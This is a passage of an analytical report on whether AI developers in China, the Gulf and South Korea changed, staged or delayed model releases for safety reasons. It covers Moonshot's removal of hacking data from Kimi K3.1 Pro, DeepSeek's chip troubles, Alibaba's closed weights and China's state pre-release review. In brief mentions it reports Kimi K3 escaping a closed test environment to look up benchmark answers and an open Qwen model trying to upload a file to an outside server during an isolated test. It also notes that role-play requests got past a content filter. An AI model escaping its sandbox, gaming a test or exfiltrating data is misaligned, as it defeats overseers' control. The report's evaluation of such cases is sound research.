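G42 said it intended to update the report every year. In early December 2026, more than a year after the report came out, G42's page for it offered only the 2025 edition. The update may be late, or it may have appeared in another form, such as the Responsible AI Compendium that G42 mentions in an announcement about its partnership with Credo AI. G42 has visibly kept its February 2025 promise to publish a report, but there is no public evidence of the external reviews it also promised.

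### Consultation at Naver and assessment at LG

Naver has run an ethics consultation process called CHEC (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations) since 2022. It applies the company's five AI ethics principles, including safety in service design and privacy protection, to particular services. Policy staff discuss a service with the people who plan and build it, from the first plans until after the launch, and suggest improvements.

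Naver stresses that CHEC does not work by "unilaterally inspecting the service". Park Woo-chul, the company lawyer who presented it at the United Nations in Geneva in December 2024, argued that ethics principles become clichés if the people applying them do not understand how a service is developed. His argument has some merit, because developers are more likely to bring a problem to a colleague who helps them solve it than to an inspector who may cancel their launch. Early advice can also prevent a problem that a final review would catch too late to fix easily.

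The same approach makes CHEC's influence very hard to observe. If a consultation changes a service while it is still a plan, outsiders have no earlier version to compare it with. Only Naver could say what would have happened otherwise, and it has said little. In its press release, Naver (2024) said it had presented practical examples of how companies put abstract principles into effect, but the examples it describes are other policies, namely an ethics code for its generative AI service and the *AI Safety Framework*. Naver does not say how many consultations took place or name any product that one of them changed.

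Even a long list of changes would mostly concern product design. If CHEC led Naver to add a clearer warning to a health chatbot, users would benefit, but that would not be evidence that Naver's board would hold back a frontier model that could help someone make a weapon. Policy staff can get a warning added by persuading a product manager, whereas holding back a model requires the board to turn down a launch that large parts of the company have worked towards.

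LG AI Research, the electronics group's laboratory, publishes an annual report on AI ethics and assesses the ethical impact of its research projects. A project may produce a model, an internal tool or only a paper, and an assessment may lead to a design change, such as cleaner training data or a different user interface, without affecting a release. Counts of projects assessed, or of problems found and fixed, therefore measure how active the reviewers are, and are evidence about releases only where LG identifies a model and states how the review affected its launch.

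### Checking a company's account of itself

Companies choose which cases to include in all these reports. Disclosing that a safety body refused a release is rarely good publicity, because customers learn that a product is late and investors learn that the company spent money on something it cannot sell. Regulators may also ask how the danger arose. Staff who draft a transparency report have good reason to prefer training figures, since these only go up.

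Developers can also have reasons to publicize a safety delay. OpenAI itself announced its concerns about Astra and could present the slowdown as responsible conduct. A developer that wants to look careful, or to hint that its models are powerful, might describe an ordinary delay as a safety decision. A report that named a refused release would therefore need as much checking as one that named none.

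The reply to this scepticism is that outsiders can check detailed reports and contradict them. METR, for example, could check Zhipu's survey answer simply by looking for the framework, which was missing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew a similar lesson from American companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recommending that firms disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet their public commitments.

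Outsiders could check some claims in a progress report more easily than others. If G42 reported that its committee had restricted a model to approved customers, anyone could test this by trying to sign up. If it reported that the committee had made the developers remove a dangerous ability, outside testers could look for that ability in the released model, although they could not tell who had asked for the removal. If it reported that the committee had blocked a model's release, they would have nothing to test. To make that claim credible, G42 would have to let an auditor see the model and the minutes of the meeting.

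## Releases changed or staged for a stated safety reason

The clearest case of a changed release in China, the Gulf or South Korea comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that did not sign the Seoul commitments. On 24 October 2026 it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and disclosed that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. It also published a test score for a similar version that it had not weakened, which gives outsiders some idea of what Moonshot would otherwise have released.

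### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro is its July model, Kimi K3, with much more training. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task and reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Moonshot offered the model in its apps and API immediately and promised the full weights by 4 November.

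Moonshot also found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the later stages of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of this part of the announcement. Moonshot attributed the improvement to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security-related material scattered through the general data for mid-training, the stage between initial training on huge amounts of text and final tuning. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, which fits the mid-training data better than the reinforcement learning tasks.

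For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed security-related data at both stages and kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Every downloaded copy lacks the removed skills, but someone with the weights, enough computing power and suitable security data could train them back in. A useful follow-up test would measure how much data and money that takes. If a few days of extra training restored the skills, the removal would mainly stop casual users.

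### Two versions on one test

Moonshot measured the effect of the data removal on an internal benchmark built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must write an attack that lets it run any code on the target while the software's usual defences are switched on. Maier reports that the version without the data removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash.

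The test appears to be small. Moonshot's four percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, and the only totals below 200 that fit them are multiples of 21.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

If the test does have 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer of them after the data was removed. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If the two versions were equally good and differed on just two tasks, with luck deciding which version solved each, the unfiltered version would solve both a quarter of the time. The removal probably did make the model worse, since models usually do worse on tasks when they have less training data for them, but two tasks are too few to say how much worse.

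Maier calls the result more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests, and the figures, taken at face value, support that reading. Training raised the score from 33.3% to 90.5%, a gain of 57.2 points, and removing the data lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The change looks slightly better from a defender's point of view, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

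The benchmark also covers only part of an attack. The model starts with the source code and a hint about a known flaw. Real attackers often have to find the flaw themselves, get into a network, move from one machine to another and avoid detection. The data removal may have weakened these skills more than the exploit score suggests, or hardly at all. Maier also gives no matching pair of scores for ordinary coding, so it is unclear how much the removal weakened the skills that Moonshot's customers pay for.

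The size of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights is a practical barrier to misuse, independent of the data. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts them at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which rules out nearly all home computers. A criminal group could still rent hardware that can run the model.

### Which frontier Moonshot meant

The data removal matters much more if the "frontier" in Moonshot's aim means the best open-weight model. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, whereas the released version scores just below it. Assuming that V4.1-Flash was the strongest open-weight model at the time, the unfiltered version would have been at least L2 for cyberattacks under the tiers that DeepSeek adopted in December, and the released version L1. But the gap between the released model and DeepSeek's may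 be a single task, so a slightly different selection of tasks could have reversed the order.

The word "absolute" suggests the other reading, in which the frontier includes closed models. Moonshot's defence of the release also suggests this, since according to Maier the company places K3.1 Pro below closed models that had been on the market for at least three months. On this reading, the data removal was necessary only if the unfiltered version would have overtaken the closed models too.

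The three-month condition makes the standard easier to meet over time because the permitted level rises whenever OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a stronger model, as with DeepSeek's tiers. The comparison also leaves out that those companies keep control over a hosted model, while Moonshot gives up that control when it publishes weights.

Moonshot argues that this is acceptable because open models also help defenders. Organisations can use them to check their own software, including old code that rarely gets a security review, and the company thinks such capability should spread gradually. The argument has some force, because a hospital or a small utility may not be able to send its code to a foreign AI service. It is also a reason not to remove too much of the capability, since finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Moonshot has not explained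 why a cut of this size is the right balance between those uses.

Moonshot published K3's weights even though the model extended the open-weight frontier in cybersecurity. In July, US and UK government testers ran K3 on ExploitBench, which follows a model through the steps of building an attack. NIST, the US standards institute whose AI centre took part, found that K3 outperformed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. K3 remained far behind closed models, scoring 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Either Moonshot became more cautious between July and October, or it cared all along about the frontier across both open and closed models, and K3 was too weak to come near it.

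### The wait for the weights

Moonshot also staged the release, offering a hosted service first and open weights later. 问舟 reported on the morning of 5 November, Beijing time (still 4 November in the Americas), that the weights had gone up on Hugging Face as promised. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) also notes that the model was available through Kimi's apps and API before the weights were released.

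This staging is poor evidence of a safety decision. K3 was staged the same way, with a hosted launch on 16 July and weights due on 27 July, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026) reports that the weights arrived as promised. The planned gap was eleven days both times, although Moonshot announced its cyber measures only for the second model. Moonshot did not present the gap as a safety measure. It may have used the time to prepare the files, help hardware partners such as Huawei get ready or sell access before competitors could host the model. It could also have watched for misuse and held back the weights if something went wrong.

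The "asterisk" on K3 was a restrictive licence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page shows that the company also published K3.1 Pro under its own licence. A licence can limit commercial competitors as easily as dangerous users, so using one does not establish a safety motive.

### Outside tests of the weakened model

Outsiders have tested K3.1 Pro's hacking ability but not the effect of the data removal. In the BB Arena benchmark, AI agents attack 100 simulated websites and APIs without source code or hints. A model solves a task only if it completes all four steps of an attack. In the 25 November results, K3.1 Pro solved 12 tasks, compared with 21 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 22 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.

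The two Chinese models rank in the same order as on Moonshot's test, but the gap is much wider. This supports Moonshot's claim that its model trails DeepSeek's. The drop from 81% on one test to 12% on the other also shows that a percentage indicates little about danger without a description of the tasks.

Indirect evidence suggests that the data removal weakened hacking ability in particular. 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' tasks, using more than 17,500 sessions. Yet K3.1 Pro solved little more than half as many hacking tasks as DeepSeek's model. That pattern would fit the removal of security data, but DeepSeek may instead have trained its model harder on security.

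An outsider would need the unfiltered version to isolate the effect of the filtering, and Moonshot has not released it. Maier wrote before the weights came out that nobody outside the company could check its numbers. Releasing the weights only partly solved this, because Moonshot alone has the model that scored 90.5% and runs the test. The company could give both versions to a government institute under a confidentiality agreement and let it publish the difference. Even without the unfiltered model, a tester could run K3 and K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench and check whether the increase is similar to the one Moonshot reported.

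A technical report on K3.1 Pro would also help. Moonshot published one for K3 with that model's weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Maier describes the K3.1 Pro announcement as a launch post that gives no information on training data or computing power. Readers therefore do not know how much material Moonshot removed or how it decided what counted as security-related.

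### Who decided

Without the data removal, the same training would have produced a different model from K3.1 Pro, so the release did change. It is less certain that Moonshot changed its plans. It may have trained the unfiltered version first, been alarmed by the score and started again with less data. It may also have planned to filter from the beginning and trained the unfiltered version only for comparison. The published scores fit both explanations, but the first would be much stronger evidence that safety testing influenced a release.

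Moonshot gave safety as the reason, and it had recent cause for concern. Constantin recalls that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped from a closed test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators, although China's draft export controls on some AI hacking tools came only about a week before the launch, probably too late to explain a change in the training data. Publicity may have been another motive, since publishing the 90.5% score let customers and investors know that Moonshot could build a stronger hacking model than the one it sold.

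The published accounts don't link the decision to a safety body. The statement about the frontier begins with "We", meaning the company, much as OpenAI's announcements about Astra did. Neither AsiaOne nor Maier mentions a committee, a vote or a responsible executive. The type of measure also makes it less likely that a committee at the end of the process made the decision, because someone had to choose the data and exercises before or during training, and the engineers who run training normally make those choices. A safety body could have set the rule they followed or sent an earlier version back. But the public record would look the same if the head of training had noticed the rising scores and acted alone.

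### Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese developers

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Alibaba and Tencent had also disclosed measures against misuse of their models. Such measures can range from a licence clause to the removal of training data. Most developers routinely put some safeguards on every model, so describing them does not show that a particular release was changed. To show that, Alibaba or Tencent would have to name a model and explain what a review led it to add, remove or postpone. Neither company is known to have given such an explanation or published a pair of scores like Moonshot's.

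Test results cannot show whether a developer weakened a model before release. On BB Arena, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash each solved nine tasks, fewer than Moonshot's deliberately weakened model, but MiniMax is not known to have weakened M3.1 Flash. A low score might mean that the developer removed dangerous data, that the model refused some tasks or that it was never good at hacking.

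Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity in June 2026. That put the company in the position Moonshot says it wants to avoid, at least on the narrower reading of "frontier". There is no known statement that Z.ai delayed, staged or weakened the model for safety. The company also didn't mention such a change to any model in its 2025 survey answers about testing for dangerous abilities. No case is known at ByteDance either.

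### The Gulf and South Korea

No Gulf or Korean developer is publicly known to have changed a release for a stated safety reason. In the Gulf, this applies to G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. In South Korea, it applies to Naver, LG, Samsung, Kakao, the telecoms operator SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage.

The absence of examples is more informative for G42 and Naver than for the other seven companies, because those two have described their review processes at length and had an obvious opportunity to mention a case. For the others, it means little more than that no example is known, and a short notice in Korean or Arabic could supply one. A developer could also have followed Moonshot's method without announcing it. If LG or the Technology Innovation Institute quietly dropped security data from a training run, users would see only a model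 that was mediocre at hacking.

| Developer | Did the release differ from what it would otherwise have been? | Did the developer give safety as the reason? | Does anything show that a safety body caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot: security data removed from K3.1 Pro | Yes; 81.0% on an internal test, against 90.5% without the removal | Yes | No |
| Moonshot: K3.1 Pro's weights published after the hosted service | Probably not; K3 had the same planned eleven-day gap | No | No |
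| Alibaba, Tencent: measures against misuse | Not shown | Safety was the purpose of the measures, but neither company is known to have tied them to a changed release | No |
| Z.ai, MiniMax, ByteDance | No case known | – | – |
| G42, Technology Innovation Institute, Humain | No case known | – | – |
| Naver, LG, Samsung, Kakao, SK Telecom, Upstage | No case known | – | – |

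## Delays and closed models with other explanations

Developers often launch models late or keep their weights closed for reasons other than a safety body's objection. Examples from Chinese companies since 2023 involve chips, revenue, copyright and regulation.

### DeepSeek's missing R2

In January 2025 DeepSeek became famous for R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its successor, R2, was due in May but did not appear. On 27 June TechNode (2025) relayed the first explanation, from the technology site The Information. According to that report, American export restrictions had made Nvidia's H20 chip scarce in China, where many R1 users ran the model on it. The Information also reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with R2's performance after months of intensive work.

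On 14 August the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, gave a different main reason for the delay. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Chinese regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for running the finished model. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) gave the same cause that day.

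The two explanations are compatible, since a company short of Nvidia chips has more reason to try Huawei's, and failed training runs leave a weaker model. Both depend on anonymous sources, and DeepSeek itself had not announced a launch date. Neither account mentions a safety test or a committee. A week after the Financial Times report, DeepSeek released another model, V3.1, in a format suited to the next generation of Chinese chips (Fortune, 2025), which is consistent with hardware being its main problem.

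A documented cause does not exclude a second one, but it removes the reason to suspect one. Suppose an outsider initially sees a 30% chance that DeepSeek will have serious chip trouble and a 5% chance that a safety body will veto the model. Suppose also that the two are independent, that either would delay the launch and that nothing else would. Once the launch is late, the chance that there was a veto is

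0.05 / (1 − 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15.

The delay alone triples the outsider's estimate. When the outsider learns that the chip trouble was real, the estimate falls back to 5%, because the model would have been late anyway. It does not fall to zero, because chip trouble is not evidence that no review took place.

### Alibaba's strongest models

Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but from January 2025 it offered the most capable ones, the Max line, only as a hosted service. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the first release of a Max model's weights to August 2026.

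The usual explanation for the closed models is money. In April 2026, just after Alibaba and Z.ai launched several models without releasing the weights, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that Chinese developers could no longer afford to give away their best models. It estimated that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. DIGITIMES reported that Alibaba had raised some cloud and storage prices by up to 34%. It also reported that analysts linked Alibaba's shift to closed models with competition in online shopping, which was cutting into profits.

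Alibaba's decision to open a Max model also had a commercial side. Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max as a hosted service on 3 August, promised the weights for the following week and gave no safety reason for releasing the hosted service first. Lv's (2026) *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* discusses the decision alongside DeepSeek's success in winning a market with open models. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* describes a plan to let anyone download the next open Qwen model but require the largest commercial users to negotiate an agreement first.

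Three months later, on 16 November, Alibaba closed the line again by launching Qwen4-Max without weights, although Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that smaller versions would be available soon. This time the company announced safety measures for a named model. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept training data on finding and fixing software flaws, removed data meant to improve attack skills, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

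Alibaba's data removal resembles what Moonshot did to K3.1 Pro, but Alibaba is not known to have published scores that show the effect, and the reports do not mention a review that called for the removal.

The removal also doesn't explain the closed weights well, because if it worked, Alibaba had less reason to withhold them for safety. Keeping the weights closed protects Alibaba's income, because other cloud companies cannot host Qwen4-Max and undercut Alibaba's price of $1.50 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads).

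Bloomberg's longer text, carried in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026) in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, links the new safeguards to a series of incidents that had raised concern about cyber risks from open-weight models. Stan mentions one of them, which the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in late October. Cohere said that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Alibaba opened a preview of Qwen4-Max about two weeks later. That was enough time for some extra tuning, but hardly enough to repeat the main training with different data.

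### Seedance 2.0 and the studios

ByteDance postponed the global launch of its video model Seedance 2.0, mainly because of copyright. This is the best-documented postponement in the region. The company had already released the model in China. It planned to launch Seedance 2.0 elsewhere in mid-March 2026, through an API for businesses and an app for consumers, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*.

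In February, after Disney and other American studios threatened legal action, ByteDance promised steps against unauthorised use of the studios' material. On 14 March, Osawa and Liu reported in *ByteDance Suspends Launch of Video AI Model After Copyright Disputes With Hollywood* that the company had suspended the global launch of its video AI model, citing two people with direct knowledge. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and ByteDance did not immediately respond to its questions (*ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) also reported that Japanese regulators had opened an investigation and that ByteDance had restricted the use of realistic faces and protected characters.

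Outsiders know Seedance's planned launch date, why the launch was blocked, how the product changed and, from The Decoder, that the legal team was handling the issues. No comparable account exists of a safety body at any developer in China, the Gulf or South Korea. The Seedance case shows that news of a blocked launch can get out of a large Chinese company, at least when foreign studios have already made the dispute public. A private objection to a model's hacking ability would have no outside company like Disney drawing attention to it.

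The restriction on realistic faces is a borderline case. Public accounts describe it as part of the response to the studios and regulators. But it also protects people against faked videos of themselves, which many companies count as a safety matter, so a safety body could have asked for it.

### China's review before launch

Chinese developers also have to pass the state pre-release review. It has four steps.

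1. The developer works out whether it must file. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require this of services for the public in mainland China that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that includes nearly every general chatbot. Tools for internal use and services offered only abroad are exempt.
2. The developer tests the service against a national standard, either with its own staff or through an outside evaluator.
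3. It submits the results and supporting documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which can test the service itself.
4. The national CAC makes the final decision and adds accepted services to a public list. Formally this is a filing, but it works much like a licence.

The Standardization Administration of China's current standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

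| Group | Risks listed | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism or pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | 20 | 40 |

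These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them in the first two groups. The full set must have at least 2,000, so the developer can choose how to divide the other 870 among the groups. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse, including questions about China's political system and history. The second set is meant to stop developers from passing by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

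The 31 risks do not include the ability to break into computers, help make biological weapons or escape human control. An answer with hacking instructions might count as illegal content, but a 90% pass mark suits offensive text better than dangerous abilities. A model could pass with up to 200 failures in a sample of 2,000 answers, but one working recipe for a weapon may be enough to cause a disaster. A model could therefore pass the state review easily and still belong in DeepSeek's highest risk tier, or fail it without posing a severe risk.

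Baidu's Ernie Bot is an early example of a long delay. Baidu presented the chatbot on 16 March 2023, let in invited users, and opened it to the public on 31 August, 168 days later. The government was still writing the rules for most of that time, and they had been in force for only 16 days when the chatbot opened, so the review itself did not take the full 168 days. Zhipu, SenseTime and Baichuan opened their chatbots to the public on the same day. It is very unlikely that four internal committees finished on the same date by chance, so the regulator almost certainly set it.

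The state review can also delay a model before the regulator sees it. If a company's staff find that only 85% of answers pass, they may send the model back for more training. A safety body may make that decision, but the reason would be a failure of content control. Companies must also repeat their own assessment after important updates, so one model can be delayed in this way several times.

In September 2025 Huawei presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that it had retrained with Zhejiang University on 1,000 Ascend chips to meet content rules. Business Today's *DeepSeek R1 Safe AI model launched by Huawei with focus on safety* (2025) reports that the retraining was meant to stop politically sensitive discussion, toxic speech and encouragement of illegal acts. The model blocked nearly 100% of politically sensitive content in ordinary conversations, but only about 40% when users disguised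 their requests, for instance as role play. Huawei said the retraining reduced general performance by less than 1%.

DeepSeek had no direct part in Huawei's retraining of R1, so the project is not evidence about DeepSeek's own reviews. The original R1 also remained available for download alongside Huawei's version. But if a developer retrained its own model in this way before launch, it could truthfully say that it had delayed and changed the release for safety, even if it had not examined any severe risk.

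### New pressure on open weights

During 2026 the Chinese government also gave developers non-commercial reasons to keep weights closed. In July, after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had come close to the best closed models, Shen (2026) reported that some researchers expected a regulatory response. One of them, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, thought China might decide such models were too dangerous to release, especially as open weights.

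On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of export-controlled technologies. Yicai's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the draft adds 14 technologies to the prohibited section and 26 to the restricted one, and describes the revision as routine. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict, but not ban, exports of tools that discover software flaws.

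The most important part of the draft for open weights may be its size limit. China could restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry said the measures were needed partly to ensure "that AI remains under human control". *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying models with restricted technology overseas but not API access. If publishing weights on an American platform such as Hugging Face counts as an export, a developer with a very large model would have a legal reason to offer only a hosted service.

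Qwen4-Max fits this pattern closely. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba published in August, before the draft. Qwen4-Max came out a month after the draft, as a hosted service only. The promised smaller versions could fall below the limit. A company can decide to keep weights closed just before release but must choose training data much earlier, so the draft could have influenced the decision to keep the weights closed without influencing the data removal.

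But Moonshot published the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3.1 Pro in early November, after the draft became public, so the draft did not stop every developer. None of the reports about Qwen4-Max quotes Alibaba as citing it. Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed long before October 2026, so revenue remains the simplest explanation. The draft may have strengthened a decision the company already wanted to make.

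### Chip licences in the Gulf

Gulf developers need American permission to buy advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to conditions including security and reporting requirements. Microsoft also invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 under an agreement with security assurances. Either the need for US permission or Microsoft's partnership with G42 could plausibly affect a model's launch.

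However, no known report describes a change in a Gulf developer's release plans that these conditions could explain. If such a report appears, the form of the release may help identify the cause. A developer without enough chips to serve millions of users can still publish the weights and let others run the model. A safety body worried about misuse would more likely want the developer to withhold the weights and run the model itself.

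### Telling the causes apart

When a model is late or closed, outsiders can look at the timing, the company's wording, whether a hosted version appeared anyway, and what changed before launch.

| Release | Timing | Hosted version | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | Missed May 2025, during reported chip trouble | None | Return to Nvidia chips for training |
| Qwen4-Max | A month after the draft export controls | Yes | Attack data removed; weights closed |
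| Seedance 2.0 outside China | On hold after the studios' legal threats | Already available in China | Limits on realistic faces and protected characters |
| Ernie Bot | Opened 16 days after the rules took effect, together with rivals | By invitation from March 2023 | Not disclosed |

Timing is most useful as evidence when a test result comes shortly before the change and nothing else happened in between. OpenAI announced its restrictions on Astra the day after it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. None of the four Chinese releases has a published test result from shortly before the change, and in all four cases something else happened at that time.

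The wording of announcements can mislead, especially in translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as the translator of the Standardization Administration of China's text points out. A company that postpones a model for *anquan* might be concerned about political content, data protection or dangerous abilities. An announcement is better evidence if it names the risk and the level the model reached.

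If a company offers a hosted version of a model without open weights, a chip shortage or a problem with the state review is a less likely explanation, because both would affect the hosted service first. The company's motive could still be safety or commerce, since a company that fears misuse and a company that wants customers would both keep the weights and sell access. The most helpful evidence for telling these motives apart is whether the change hurt the company's business. Alibaba can earn money from closed weights, so keeping them closed needs no safety explanation. Removing attack data is better evidence of concern about misuse, because it may make the model less useful to customers who test their own defences.

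A hidden safety reason is still possible. "Dissatisfied with its performance" could, in principle, include a chief executive's worries about how a model behaves, and no general rule obliges these companies to explain a delay. The draft export controls may even encourage developers to stay silent about a safety reason, or to blame chips or revenue instead. A developer that announced its model was too good at hacking to publish would be telling the government that the model might have the world-leading abilities officials want to restrict.

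Companies can also cite safety to hide a commercial reason. Customers who expected free weights will probably accept a warning about cyberattacks more readily than a request for payment. Alibaba's smaller Qwen4 models could provide a partial check. If the company removes the attack data from those too and then publishes their weights, the removal would be hard to explain by revenue alone, because filters on Alibaba's servers cannot block misuse of models that run elsewhere.

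## Safety results at launch and outside tests of released models

Publishing test results before a launch would help outsiders tell whether a delay was for safety or commercial reasons, but Chinese developers rarely do so. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, measured how often they publish results by reviewing 857 models released by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

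### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis counted a release as having a safety result only if the developer had published a finding from a safety evaluation that the researchers could match to that model. A general statement that the company tests its models did not count.

| What was public about the release | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A claim of testing, without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
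| A mention only in press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

Only nine of the 31 results, covering 1.1% of all releases, were available at or before launch. Those nine are the most useful for judging safety bodies, because they show that somebody in the company had a test result while there was still time to change the release. The other 22 came out later, and the developers may have run those tests before or after launch.

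Start-ups published safety results for 20 of their 317 releases (6.3%), compared with 11 of 540 (2.0%) for the large companies. The large companies can afford the tests more easily, so cost alone does not explain the difference. Start-ups may have more to gain from detailed technical reports, since they have to win over developers who don't already use their cloud services.

The percentages also depend on what counts as one release. Developers often publish a model in several sizes and formats, and one safety report may cover the whole family or only its largest member. If the average family had five variants and each of the 31 results belonged to a different family, the 857 releases would form about 171 families. Of those, 18% would have a safety result, five times the published share, and only about 5% would have one at launch. Counting differently could therefore make the developers look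 much better overall, but results at launch would probably still be rare.

SemiAnalysis measured only whether companies disclosed safety tests. China Economic Review notes that the companies could have tested their models privately, and that many must have done so for the state pre-release review. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that companies also have internal safety benchmarks. The 813 releases without any disclosure must therefore include some models that were tested.

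However, the private tests may not have covered severe risks. Law professor Zhang Linghan said in an interview summarised by the newsletter ChinAI that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave). The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

Several developers disclosed more after the count ended. In October, Moonshot published paired scores for K3.1 Pro, and in November Alibaba described the data it had removed from Qwen4-Max. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release. When Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November, it promised the weights and system cards (its term for model cards) "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026).

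Tencent could have acted on the tests, because outside testers were at work before anyone could use the model and it could still have withheld the weights after the launch. To know whether it did, outsiders would need the testers' findings and a list of what Tencent changed in response. If Tencent published the cards with the weights, it published the results late for the hosted service but on time for the open-weight release.

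### DeepSeek-R1's evaluation in Nature

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. A detailed safety evaluation followed 240 days later, on 17 September, in a peer-reviewed paper on the model in Nature. The evaluation became public partly because the paper's referees had asked for more information about safety.

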